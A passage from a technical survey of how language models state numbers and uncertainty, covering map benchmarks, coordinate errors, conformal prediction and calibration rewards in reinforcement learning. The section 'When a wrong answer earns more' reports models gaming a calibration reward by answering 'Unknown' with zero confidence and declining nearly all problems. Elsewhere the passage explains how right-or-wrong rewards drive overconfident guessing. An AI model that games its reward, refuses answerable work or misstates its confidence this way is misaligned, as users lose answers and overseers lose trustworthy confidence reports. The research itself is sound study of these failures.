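On the 70 direct questions, GPT-6 Luna, a small and cheap model, scored 3.1% from memory. Nearly all of that came from compass directions, which it got right 20% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. More reasoning took over four times as long and cost about four times as much, but raised its overall score to only 4.3%, since reasoning can't recover an address the model never learned. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score from memory, at 12.0%.

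Choudhary and colleagues then connected GPT-6 Luna to three sets of tools for querying map data, including Limo, their own:

| Tools | Accuracy | Tool calls per question | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 0 | about 2,500 |
| Limo | 99.3% | 2.66 | 19,200 |
| NERV | 50.8% | 5.32 | 32,200 |
| a-tsitanov | 75.8% | 4.10 | 46,900 |

With Limo, the model used 7.7 times as many tokens as without tools, but most of these were cheap input tokens, so the cost per question rose only by a factor of 2.2, to about $0.0004. Answers took 0.2 seconds longer. The other two toolsets lacked some operations. For instance, a-tsitanov has no routing tool, and the model got every route wrong with that toolset.

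The correct answers behind the 99.3% score come from the same map data and the same routing and address software that Limo uses. The score therefore shows that the model chose the right tools and copied their output faithfully, but not that the map is right. The researchers also designed both the test and the winning toolset, so it is no surprise that the tools cover all seven operations.

The test covers a single town of about 36 km², and models might have scored better on a famous city from memory. In a preliminary check with ten questions per operation, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash generally made larger errors in West Lafayette and Indianapolis than in Chicago and New York, but they made errors of hundreds of meters to several kilometers across the four cities. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that models also struggle with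 big cities. Three open models described places at given coordinates in Los Angeles and London, and two did worse than a baseline that picked descriptions at random.

These results have little bearing on distances between cities. An error of 500 m fails LimoBench by a wide margin, but it changes a distance of 2,280 km by at most 0.02%.

### Six decimals and a 300-meter error

Coordinates make it easy to sound precise. The sixth decimal place of a latitude represents 11 cm on the ground. Abbasi, Weinberger and colleagues (2025), in *The World As Large Language Models See It*, asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash 100 times each for the coordinates of St. Anne's Column, a monument in Innsbruck, Austria. The models gave six decimal places because the prompt requested them, but both were usually wrong by the third.

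Abbasi and colleagues separated the systematic offset, which is how far the average answer lies from the truth, from the random scatter around that average:

| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Offset | 214 m north, 39 m east | 316 m north, 2–3 m east |
| Scatter, north–south | 153 m | 18.5 m |
| Scatter, east–west | 32 m | 15 m |
| Typical error of one answer | 268 m | 317 m |

The squares of the offset and the scatter add up to the square of the typical error, as in the earlier formula for repeated sampling. Averaging all 100 answers removes most of the scatter, which reduces GPT-4o's error to about 218 m but leaves Gemini's at 316 m. Gemini's answers were much less scattered than GPT-4o's, but their average was further from the monument. Someone who used that scatter to estimate Gemini's uncertainty would draw an ellipse extending 45 m north and south of its center to hold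 95% of the answers, but the monument is about seven times that far from the center.

The study gives the true position to six decimal places, but the position is less precise than that. It converts to exactly 47°15′56″ N, 11°23′39″ E, so someone probably rounded it to whole seconds. One second of latitude is about 31 m, which is too little to explain the offsets.

Abbasi and colleagues suspect that famous sights north of the column, such as the Golden Roof, pull the answers toward them. If so, the habit of defaulting to well-known places also applies over distances of a few streets. But they tested only one monument. Repeating the test with monuments north of the famous sights would show whether the offset reverses.

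All the answers come from the same model and share its offset. *Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition* (2026) therefore uses the scatter among answers only as a first filter for nutrition data, and checks even the answers that agree.

In *GeoLocSFT* (2025), Qwen 2.5 32B gave the same coordinates for a photo in all ten attempts, 23.550 and −46.633. These match central São Paulo except for a missing minus sign on the latitude, which puts them in the middle of the Atlantic. The sign may have been lost in printing. If the model left it out, all ten answers were about 5,200 km from São Paulo.

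A place mentioned in the prompt can also make answers cluster around it. *GeoContext* (2026) gave models photos along with a reference point up to 6 km from where each photo was taken. The models mostly answered with the reference point itself when the scene had no readable clues. They relied on it much less when there were such clues, especially if the point was far from the photo's true location.

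GPT-4o underestimated the elevations of 840 points across Austria by 114 m on average and Gemini by 44 m, but errors at individual points reached about 1,300 m and 1,800 m. A small average error therefore doesn't mean that a model's answer for a particular point is reliable.

### No tested ranges for distances

No published study seems to have asked language models for a range or a confidence score for the distance between two named places. Epstein and colleagues' estimation questions cover many kinds of quantities and don't single out distances. It is therefore unknown how often a model's 90% range for a distance would contain the true value.

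In the closest related study, *From Pixels to Places*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) had ten models guess where photos were taken, giving coordinates and a confidence score from 1 to 5. The score alone was not a reliable guide to accuracy. Its calibration is also hard to check, because a score of 4 doesn't correspond to any probability or to any distance within which the guess should fall.

The spread of repeated answers is another possible signal. Mioduski (2025), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Geolocating Colonial Virginia Land Grants*, located 43 old land grants from their written descriptions. Combining five answers from one model brought the average error to 19.2 km, and Mioduski suggests using the distance between candidate locations as a sign of confidence. In the Innsbruck results, however, the model with less spread had the larger error, so this signal may be unreliable.

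The point-radius method, used to map museum specimens, is a good format for expressing such doubt. A person records a coordinate and a circle of uncertainty around it, which takes 5 to 15 minutes per specimen. Language models can now do much of this work, but *Georeferencing complex relative locality descriptions with large language models* (2025) produces no measure of uncertainty, and *Georeferencing Non-Gazetteered Place Names using Biological Specimen Records* (2026) leaves it to future research. If a model could give a well-calibrated radius for each place, the sum of the two radii would be the margin of error on the distance. With radii of 5 km and 10 km around the two points in Brazil, the distance would be between 2,265 and 2,295 km.

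## Correcting numbers and ranges without retraining the model

Developers can't easily stop a model from getting a dose wrong, but they can ask for it several times and choose among the answers, or widen the model's ranges by an amount calculated from past errors.

### Which number to show

Suppose a model is asked for a dose many times and answers 0.5 mg 25% of the time, 5 mg 40% of the time and 50 mg 35% of the time. The most common answer is 5 mg. So is the median, since 25% of the answers are lower and 35% are higher. The mean is

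0.25 × 0.5 + 0.40 × 5 + 0.35 × 50 = 19.6 mg,

a dose the model never proposed.

Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs*, explain that each choice is best for a different penalty. The most common answer is best if only an exact match counts, the median gives the smallest average error, and the mean gives the smallest average squared error. If the three percentages are the true chances, the candidates compare like this:

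| Dose given | Chance of an exact match | Average error | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 mg | 25% | 19.1 mg | 29.4 mg |
| 5 mg | 40% | 16.9 mg | 26.7 mg |
| 19.6 mg | 0% | 21.3 mg | 22.4 mg |
| 50 mg | 35% | 30.4 mg | 37.7 mg |

The mean has the lowest expected squared error even though it is certain to be wrong. Squaring makes one error of 45 mg count as much as a hundred errors of 4.5 mg, which pulls the best answer toward 50 mg. That makes the mean a poor choice for doses. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 6.3 mg, while the median is 5 mg on both the linear and logarithmic scales. If each milligram of overestimate is penalized 19 times as heavily as each milligram of underestimate, the best answer drops to 0.5 mg.

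The median is also steadier than the most common answer. If six percentage points of probability moved from 5 mg to 50 mg, the most common answer would change to 50 mg, but the median would still be 5 mg.

Ordinary decoding always looks for the most probable text, which suits scoring by exact match. Lukasik and colleagues tested using the mean or median of 16 answers per question instead, on Google's PaLM-2 models. When the models predicted how similar people would rate two sentences on a scale from 0 to 5, the mean reduced the root-mean-square error from 1.078 to 1.028 for the smallest model and from 0.628 to 0.610 for the largest. For star ratings of products, the median reduced the average error from 0.495 to 0.474 for the smallest model and from 0.294 to 0.291 for the largest. These gains are small and shrink as models grow, perhaps because larger models' answers vary less.

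Sampling also requires more computation for each answer, as *RELISH* (2026) notes, though hidden-state probes like those of Piskorz and colleagues might estimate the median without sampling.

The average error also indicates how uncertain the model is. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann, 2026) proves that it is a lower bound on the average distance between the model's answers and the true value. In the example, the answers are at least 16.9 mg from the true dose on average, whatever that dose is, because no number is closer to them on average than the median. A wide spread therefore always means that many of the answers are far off, but a narrow spread doesn't show that they are close to the true dose.

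### Correcting the percentages first

Choosing well among the answers doesn't help much if the percentages the model assigns them are misleading. *TRACT* (2025) points out that the mean can still have a high error when a model has had only ordinary training. One remedy is to correct the percentages using questions with known answers before choosing a number.

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Aware Calibration*, did this with four Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models, asking each question 20 times. Their correction is

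corrected shares = softmax(W × log(raw shares) + b),

where softmax turns any list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The table of weights W and the list of offsets b come from the questions with known answers. They allow the correction to capture patterns such as "when this model mostly answers 4, the truth is usually 3".

On the sentence-similarity task, Qwen3-30B-A3B had an average error of 1.19 with ordinary decoding, 1.18 with the best choice from the raw percentages, and 0.67 after the correction. A simpler correction that could only flatten or sharpen the percentages left the error at 1.18, so the error came mostly from favoring the wrong ratings, not just from overconfidence. On a task that rated a text's correctness from 0 to 4, the corrected rating was never 4. When the raw answers favored 4, a rating of 3 gave a smaller error on average.

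This method works only when all the questions share a fixed list of possible answers, as they do for ratings but not for doses or distances. A developer could still use it to decide whether to show a dose at all, because Tomov and colleagues also tested a choice between answering and abstaining. The scoring rule favored answering if the chance of being right was at least 25%, but the learned correction led to an answer only when the raw confidence was above about 70%, a sign of how overconfident the raw figures were. The correction improves results on average but can make an individual answer worse.

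### Ranges from token probabilities

Token probabilities can supply a range. Epstein and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini on FermiEval, their test with powers of ten as answers. They told the model to reply with only a whole number and collected the 20 most probable first tokens. They then rescaled the probabilities of the whole numbers among these tokens to add up to 100%.

Suppose the result for the weight of all ants is a 50% probability for 11, 25% for 10, 12% for 12, 8% for 9 and 5% for 13. To build a 90% range, we include numbers, starting with the most likely, until their total probability passes 90%. The first three reach 87% and the fourth brings the total to 95%, so the range is 9 to 12.

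If such ranges are too narrow, a temperature T can flatten the distribution by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. With T = 2, the five probabilities become 34%, 24%, 17%, 14% and 11%. The first four now add up to only 89%, so the range grows to 9 to 13. Epstein and colleagues chose the temperature with the best interval score on their training questions. This step uses known answers, although they describe the method as needing no calibration questions.

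| Requested level | Coverage, stated ranges | Coverage, token ranges | Score, stated ranges | Score, token ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.63 | 0.85 | 27.9 | 33.3 |
| 95% | 0.59 | 0.89 | 55.6 | 52.7 |
| 99% | 0.64 | 0.90 | 237.6 | 191.0 |

Coverage rose at every level, but the interval score (lower is better) got worse at 90%, where each power of ten outside the range adds only 20 points. The token ranges were presumably so wide there that the extra width outweighed the benefit of fewer misses. At 99% the same miss adds 200 points, so having fewer misses outweighs the extra width.

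The method works on exponents because most of them fit in one token. A distance such as 2,280 km would require adding up the probabilities of many digit sequences, and even a negative exponent usually starts with a minus sign, which doesn't show which number will follow. Epstein and colleagues could run the method only on GPT-4o-mini because the other providers didn't release enough probabilities. Today it is mainly useful for open-weight models.

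### Conformal prediction step by step

Conformal prediction needs nothing from inside the model, but it does need questions with known answers. The most common version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Ask the model for a range, from L to U, on each of n calibration questions.
2. Give each range a score, max(L − y, y − U), where y is the true value. This is how far the truth lies outside the range, and it is negative if the truth lies inside.
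3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at rank ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call it q.
4. Lower the bottom of every new range by q and raise the top by q.

For example, nine calibration questions with powers of ten as answers might have scores of −2, −1, −1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 4. For 80% coverage the rank is ⌈0.8 × 10⌉ = 8, so q is the eighth-smallest score, 2. If the model gives a range of 10 to 12 for the weight of all ants, widening it by 2 at each end gives a corrected range of 8 to 14.

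This works because, if the new question is drawn from the same source as the other nine, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. The new score therefore has at least an 8 in 10 chance of being no higher than the eighth-lowest of the nine known scores, in which case the corrected range contains the true value. This requires no assumptions about the model, so it holds even if the original ranges were random, though they would then need a lot of widening.

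High confidence requires more questions. The rank can't be larger than the number of scores, so 99% coverage requires

0.99 × (n + 1) ≤ n, which means n ≥ 99.

With 98 questions, the formula sets q to the 99th of 98 scores. No such score exists, so by convention q is infinite and the range includes every number. With 99 questions, q is the worst score, so one badly worded question or one error in the answer key can determine the width of every later range.

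Even then, 99% is only the average over all possible calibration sets. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025) gives the formula for how coverage varies between sets. About one in seven sets of 99 questions produces ranges with a true coverage below 98%, so they miss more than twice as often as intended. The paper proposes fitting a curve to the largest misses and extrapolating beyond them, which keeps the range finite even with too few questions. The guarantee then depends on how well the curve fits. The paper applies this method to river floods, where the law can require very high confidence, and not to language models.

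### Results in FermiEval

Epstein and colleagues had 500 training questions, which is enough for 99%, since q is then the fifth-worst score. At their highest level, 99.8%, it is the worst one. After the correction, all three of the main models had close to the requested coverage. Their average interval scores also improved:

| Requested level | Stated ranges | After conformal correction | Reduction |
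|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29.3 | 21.9 | 25% |
| 95% | 59.5 | 43.0 | 28% |
| 99% | 292.7 | 118.8 | 59% |

For GPT-4o-mini, conformal correction also beat the token ranges at every level, with scores of 20.8, 42.7 and 109.0.

The corrected ranges may still be too wide to be useful, because adding to an exponent multiplies the quantity. Widening the exponent range 10 to 12 by 2 on each side changes "10 billion to 1 trillion pounds of ants" to "100 million to 100 trillion". The bounds and answers in FermiEval are whole exponents, so even the smallest widening moves each bound by a factor of ten.

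The 99% scores suggest that the real widening was much larger. If the ranges still missed the answer on exactly 1% of the questions, GPT-4o-mini's score of 109 equals the average width plus twice the average size of a miss, both in powers of ten, so at least one of those averages must be above 36. A range spanning 36 powers of ten is of little use for a question such as the weight of all ants, but a few extreme questions may be responsible for the high score, since the test allows answers up to 10 to the 100th power.

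Doses would also need a logarithmic scale, but with much smaller steps. Widening every range by 20 mg at each end would hardly matter for a drug taken at 800 mg and would be absurd for one taken at 0.5 mg. With base-10 logarithms, widening the range by q = 0.3 at each end roughly halves the lower bound and doubles the upper one, whatever the drug.

### Scaling the correction to each range

Hobor and colleagues made the correction proportional to the model's own doubt. They divided the distance between the model's best guess and the truth by the width of the stated range, and found q from these ratios. The new range is

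best guess ± q × stated width.

The correction therefore widens vague answers more than precise ones. It brought the coverage of the 95% ranges, which had been 44% at best, close to 95% for most combinations of model, reasoning effort and dataset.

The correction again made the ranges wider. The value of q was typically between 2 and 5, which Hobor and colleagues describe as ranges growing by a factor of 2 to 5. By their formula, though, the new range extends q times the original width to each side, so it is 4 to 10 times as wide. If a model estimates that 10% of Germans are extremely conscientious, with a range of 7.4% to 12.6%, a q of 2 changes the range to −0.4% to 20.4%.

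Their calibration sets were also small, with about 30 answers per dataset (30% of the answers to about 100 questions). With 30 answers, the 95% correction depends on the worst one. They advise collecting at least 15 answers, but by the rank formula, 95% coverage needs at least 19.

Scaling by width also helps only if the model gives wider ranges when its errors are larger. In Renda and colleagues' test, it did so reliably only for health statistics.

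### An average over all questions

A 95% guarantee from conformal prediction applies to the whole stream of questions, not to each one. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor whose predictions come with 95% ranges. The guarantee could still hold if the ranges were wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they were right often enough for everyone else. Similarly, if a chatbot gets equal numbers of questions about 20 drugs, its ranges could miss the right dose every time for one drug and still reach 95% coverage.

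Models' stated ranges also tend to miss large quantities more often than small ones, so a single correction for all questions would tend to make the ranges for small quantities wider than necessary and leave those for large quantities too narrow. It could also leave ranges too narrow for distances in regions that models know poorly.

Barber and colleagues describe earlier proofs that guaranteeing coverage for every individual case, with no assumptions about the data, requires ranges of infinite average width. They then considered a weaker goal, 95% coverage for every group that makes up at least 10% of cases. One crude way to achieve this is to require 99.5% coverage overall. Misses then make up at most 0.5% of all cases, and so at most 5% of any such group, even if they all fall within it. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do meaningfully better, so the ranges have to be very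 wide.

The guarantee also fails if the new questions differ from the calibration questions. A correction learned from textbook doses for adults comes with no guarantee when a parent asks about a toddler's dose. Each new version of the model needs its own correction, because its errors will be different.

### Corrections that adapt to the question

The developer can get better results by naming the groups in advance. The simplest method, Mondrian conformal prediction, computes a separate correction for each group. For 99% coverage, each drug or region needs its own 99 questions, and the groups can't overlap.

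Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, allow groups to overlap, so a question can count under both "antibiotics" and "children". Their method guarantees the chosen coverage in every listed group. Its simpler version can overshoot, by at most

number of groups / ((n + 1) × the group's share of questions).

With 10 groups and 10,000 calibration questions, coverage for a group that makes up 5% of the questions is at most 2 percentage points too high. With 1,000 questions the limit is 20 points, so the ranges could be needlessly wide. A failure in a group that nobody listed would also go unnoticed.

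Other methods use the question itself to estimate how large the error is likely to be. Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, convert each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A small network uses this list to predict how strict the filter for doubtful claims should be, and a conformal step then corrects the network's errors. With Mistral 7B, a single threshold was too strict about inventions and too lenient about landmarks. The adaptive version came much closer to the target on both topics and kept the overall guarantee.

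Their tests covered factual claims and multiple-choice questions, not ranges. For numbers, *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) applies several adaptive methods to the scores that models give when grading text. One of them, conformalized quantile regression, first trains a separate model to predict the lower and upper bounds for each case. It then applies a conformal correction to both bounds, which widens the range or, if the predicted range was too wide, narrows it. Nobody seems to have tried any of these methods on doses or distances between named places.

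### Pooling repeated ranges

One way to correct a range without known answers is to ask the model for it many times. Epstein and colleagues prove that if the perception-tunnel account holds, and each query uses a random slice of the model's full distribution, the 5th percentile of the lower bounds and the 95th percentile of the upper bounds give the correct 90% range.

As before, β is the share of the distribution in the slice. Let I be the share below the slice, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 − β. Write F(L) for the share of the full distribution below a stated lower bound L. Then

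F(L) = I + αβ/2, which is spread evenly from αβ/2 to 1 − β + αβ/2,

α/2 quantile of F(L) = αβ/2 + (α/2)(1 − β) = α/2.

The size of the slice cancels out. For example, with β = 0.65 and a 90% range, the stated lower bounds fall between the 3.25th and 38.25th percentiles of the full distribution. One twentieth of the way between those percentiles is 3.25 + 0.05 × 35 = 5, the correct percentile for the lower bound. The upper bound works the same way.

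With 20 repeats, sampling error would typically move that figure by about 2 points. A 99% range needs the 0.5th percentile, which takes about 200 repeats to estimate.

The method depends on the ranges varying between queries. If a model answers "40 to 60 mg" every time, repeating the query 200 times adds computation without improving the range. Fortuna and Bertalanič found shared errors on FermiEval's questions, so pooling may do little for the questions it was designed for.

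### When agreement misleads

Agreement among samples is misleading when they all contain the same error, and other signals from the same model are also less reliable in that case. Tan and colleagues tested several of these signals on errors that Llama 3.1 8B repeated in every sample. On science questions, the model's token probabilities ranked a right answer above a wrong one 82% of the time when the errors varied between samples, but 63% of the time when the errors were always the same. For a probe trained on the model's internal state, the figure fell from 92% to 79%.

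A second model can recover part of the loss. Tan and colleagues fed each answer to Qwen2.5-14B and trained another probe on that model's internal state. Combining the two probes raised the figure for repeated errors from 79% to 87%. In a separate comparison of four checking models, a larger model from a different family helped most, but even a 3-billion-parameter model helped a little. The answers were names and short phrases, so these figures may not apply to numbers.

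Checking against known answers is more direct, because it reveals an error however often the model repeats it. But ordinary conformal prediction corrects such errors inefficiently, by widening the range in both directions. If a model always writes grams where it should write milligrams, its ranges are 1,000 times too high, and the standard correction lowers the bottom end and raises the top end by a factor of up to 1,000. Barber and colleagues mention a variant that corrects the two ends separately. With enough calibration questions, it could move both ends down together and keep the range about as narrow as before. That works only if the mistake is equally common in the new questions, and a developer who notices such a pattern would do better to fix the units.

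## Training models to state numbers with honest uncertainty

Training changes what a model writes, whereas statistical corrections fix its numbers afterward. However, the usual way of training reasoning models makes their stated confidence less well calibrated.

In reinforcement learning, the model answers each question several times, a formula gives each attempt a score called the reward, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For questions with a known answer, the reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Suppose a dose of 5 mg has a 40% chance of being right. Writing "5 mg" scores 0.4 on average and "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing scores higher whenever the guess has any chance of being right. The reward is also the same whether the model adds "40% confident" or "99% confident". Kalai and colleagues criticized benchmarks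 on similar grounds, but a reward matters more because it directly changes the model.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured the effect on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They trained it on questions that require combining facts from several documents, and removed some of the relevant documents to create doubt. With the ordinary reward, the model got 63.0% of the test questions right and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.37. Because the ECE matches the 37% of questions it got wrong, the model must have stated close to 100% confidence in nearly every answer.

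### A reward for honest confidence

Their remedy is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes a confidence q between 0 and 1 along with its answer, and the reward becomes

reward = correctness − (q − correctness)²,

where correctness is 1 or 0. The subtracted term is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule for yes-or-no outcomes. For a dose, it works out like this:

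| Stated confidence | Dose is right | Dose is wrong | Average if the chance is 50% | Average if the chance is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.65 |

If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states that chance as q, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². For any given answer, the reward is highest when q equals p, so it favors stating the true chance. The average reward is then p², which is largest for the answer most likely to be right, so the reward also favors giving that answer.

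On the document questions, RLCR cut the ECE from 0.37 to 0.03, while accuracy barely changed (from 63.0% to 62.1%). On math problems, the ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.10, also with little change in accuracy. Most of the improvement came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues instead prompted the ordinarily trained model to analyze its doubts first, its ECE on the document questions fell only to 0.34.

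RLCR did less well at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its confidence ranked a right answer above a wrong one 69% of the time, compared with 72% for the token probabilities of the ordinarily trained model's answers. A classifier trained to predict correctness was nearly as well calibrated as RLCR, with an ECE of 0.07 on the document questions and 0.10 on math, but it requires running a second model.

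### Quantities need a tolerance first

Damani and colleagues graded the document questions by exact match. For a distance or an estimate, the developer has to choose how close an answer must be to count as correct before RLCR can be usefully applied.

The choice of tolerance determines what the model's confidence means. A model trained with a 10% tolerance learns to state the chance of being within 10%, which doesn't help a reader who needs 1%. A strict tolerance also gives the model little reward to learn from. In the earlier example, a blind guess at a town's population between 1,000 and 100,000 has about a 4% chance of being within 10% of the truth. The best average reward is the square of that chance, or about 0.002. With a tolerance of a factor of two, the chance is 30% and the reward is 0.09. Whatever the tolerance, the reward doesn't depend on how far outside it an answer falls.

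One solution is to vary the tolerance during training and state it in the prompt, as LifeEval does in testing. Another is to let the model list several candidates. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average Brier score. For a dose, the output might be 5 mg at 40%, 50 mg at 35% and 0.5 mg at 25%, which is much more informative than "5 mg, 40% confident". On a medical diagnosis task, the sets contained more correct answers than three separate samples from an RLCR model (0.77 against 0.65 on average), but the first answer was right less often (43% against 55%). With numbers, the reward would also need a rule against near-duplicates, because 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1 mg could all fall within the tolerance and count as three correct answers.

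### When a wrong answer earns more

RLCR depends on the balance between its correctness reward and its calibration penalty. If the calibration penalty is the only term, an answer with a 40% chance of being right, stated with 40% confidence, earns −0.24 on average. A dose of a million milligrams, stated with zero confidence, earns 0, the highest possible score, because the answer is certain to be wrong and the stated confidence is therefore perfectly calibrated.

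Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, showed that this happens in practice. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B with different rewards on math problems and on document questions like those of Damani and colleagues. These are some of the resulting accuracies:

| Reward | BigMath, medium | DeepMath, easy | Missing documents, easy | Missing documents, hard |
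|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 75.5% | 53.1% | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Brier penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness, Brier penalty doubled | 75.2% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 69.8% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| RLCR | 74.8% | 51.1% | 63.2% | 20.3% |

Doubling the penalty changes the best average reward from p² to 2p² − p, where p is the chance of being right. The new reward is negative whenever p is below 50%, so the model then does better by giving up. Some of the trained models did answer "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

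Rewarding a model for declining dose questions when it is more likely wrong than right could lead it to decline nearly all of them. On DeepMath, a model trained with this kind of reward declined practically every problem, including the easy ones, about half of which it could have learned to solve. Perhaps few of its early answers had a better than even chance of being right, and once it stopped trying it couldn't improve. The same reward did almost no damage on BigMath, and Tan, Lin and colleagues can't yet predict when the problem will appear.

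They also designed rewards that punish overconfidence more than underconfidence, which may suit doses better. One gives a reward of q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. If the true chance is 50%, stating 70% lowers the average reward by 0.055 and stating 30% lowers it by 0.032, whereas under RLCR either lowers it by 0.04. Models trained this way were less overconfident. In theory this reward never favors a wrong answer, yet accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems fell to 33.1%.

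### Rewarding small errors

Dhaliwal, Tadayon and colleagues (2026), in *From Critic to Confidence*, avoid a sharp cutoff by paying for closeness. Their method, CARE-PPO, builds on a common algorithm that trains two models side by side. One writes the answers, and the other, called the critic, predicts how much reward they will earn. Developers usually discard the critic after training. Here the reward depends on the size of the error, so the critic's prediction can serve as a confidence score. They tried two rewards:

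linear reward = −error
Gaussian reward = 8 × exp(−error² / (2 × 10²))

The Gaussian reward, divided by 8, is 1 for a perfect answer, 0.75 for an error of 7.5 and about 0.01 for an error of 30. The number 10 still acts as a tolerance, but the reward falls gradually as the error grows instead of dropping sharply at 10.

In one task the model estimates the grams of carbohydrate in a meal from a description, which people with diabetes need in order to choose an insulin dose. In the other it estimates the price of a household appliance in dollars. The baselines were the original Qwen-3 models, supervised training on worked examples, and a right-or-wrong reward with a tolerance of 7.5 g or $5. The average errors were:

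| Training | Carbohydrate, 4B model | Carbohydrate, 8B model | Price, 4B model | Price, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.07 g | 15.37 g | $18.77 | $18.62 |
| Worked examples | 10.23 g | 9.51 g | $12.48 | $11.59 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 14.58 g | 12.38 g | $14.97 | $15.03 |
| CARE-PPO, linear | 11.07 g | 11.43 g | $12.56 | $12.69 |
| CARE-PPO, Gaussian | 11.50 g | 10.42 g | $14.37 | $13.57 |

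Worked examples gave the most accurate numbers, but those models' confidence was a poor guide to their errors. Dhaliwal and colleagues tested confidence by dropping the least confident answers first and checking how quickly the average error of the rest fell. The critic did better than either token probabilities or stated confidence on both tasks and at both model sizes.

This test checks only whether confidence ranks the answers correctly. A critic score of 0.75 could mean either a guaranteed error of 7.5 g or a 75% chance of a perfect answer and a 25% chance of being 100 g off, so it isn't the probability of any particular outcome. Those two cases are very different for someone about to inject insulin. The linear version is easier to interpret because its critic predicts the average error in grams.

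The results also depend on the soft tolerance more than the paper suggests. The paper describes performance as relatively stable for tolerances from 8 to 12, but the average carbohydrate error was 15.92 g at 8 and 11.72 g at 10.

### Eight ordered bins

A model can also spread probability over a list of ranges and earn a reward for the whole forecast. Khan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GPU Forecasters*, had GPT-OSS-20B predict how much faster a candidate program would run on a graphics chip than a reference program. The speedups fall into eight ordered bins on a log scale. With F_k as the forecast probability of the first k bins, and y as the correct bin, the reward is

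correctness + 1 − (1/7) × Σ (F_k − 1{y ≤ k})², summed over k = 1 to 7.

Correctness is 1 if the likeliest bin is the right one, and the rest is the CRPS for bins. If the truth is bin 5, a forecast that puts everything on bin 6 loses 1/7 and one that puts everything on bin 8 loses 3/7. The Brier score, which Khan and colleagues tested as an alternative, charges both the full penalty of 1. One would expect the CRPS to work better for quantities, but it didn't:

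| Added to the correctness reward | Change in ECE | Change in average speedup error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.031 | +0.118 |
| CRPS | −0.025 | +0.100 |
| Brier score | −0.106 | +0.130 |

The untrained model had an ECE of 0.441, and even the Brier version remained badly miscalibrated, at about 0.335. Speedup error was 0.643 before training, and every reward made it worse. Khan and colleagues call the order of the two scores unexpected. One possible reason is that the CRPS penalized most misses so lightly that the correctness term dominated. The result comes from one model and six programming tasks, which is too little evidence to abandon the CRPS for distances.

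Their data also show that ECE can improve even when a model is often confident in answers that are far off. Training on correctness alone improved ECE slightly, but afterward the model was often confident about speedups it got wrong by a wide margin. After training that also used the Brier score, the model's errors were almost steadily smaller at higher confidence.

### Training on ranges and quantiles

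Rewarding ranges would have an advantage over RLCR, in which the model produces the answer that its confidence refers to and so can produce one that is surely wrong. With an interval score or the CRPS, the question fixes the quantity, so the model can't improve its score by having less information. These scores also don't require a tolerance. The log-scale interval score that Epstein and colleagues use for testing could serve as the reward, with its sign reversed so that higher is better.

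No published study seems to have used this score to train a language model to write ranges. *Can Tabular Foundation Models Amortize Statistical Inference?* (2026) takes a similar approach, combining an interval score with rewards for coverage and penalties for width, but for a model that works on tables of data.

Training on quantiles has a better record. In *Quantile Regression with Large Language Models for Price Prediction*, Vedula, Dhyani and colleagues (2025) replaced the part of Mistral-7B that writes text with 200 outputs, one per quantile, and trained the model on the pinball loss averaged over all of them. On Amazon products, its median was off by 16.86% on average, against 20.81% for a version that predicted a single price, and it was better calibrated than simpler methods. But the model can no longer explain its estimate or answer anything else. The researchers also had Claude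 3.5 Sonnet remove listings with implausible prices from the test data as well as the training data, which may have removed some of the cases where ranges fail.

A method from November 2026 keeps the digits. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels*, train a model on the total probability of every number compatible with a report. If a source gives a distance as 2,300 km to the nearest hundred, the compatible whole numbers run from 2,250 to 2,349. With four fixed digits, their total probability is

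P(22) × P(5 to 9, given 22) + P(23) × P(0 to 4, given 23).

The method covers 100 numbers without checking each one, and it doesn't teach the model anything false about the last digit. It also handles bounds such as "over 1,000" and can compute the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). It improved the probabilities that models gave to real drug-safety measurements, about a third of which are bounds. The developer must fix the number of digits, the unit and the possible range in advance, so the method doesn't apply directly to a number in the middle of a chat.

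### Losses that treat 4 as close to 5

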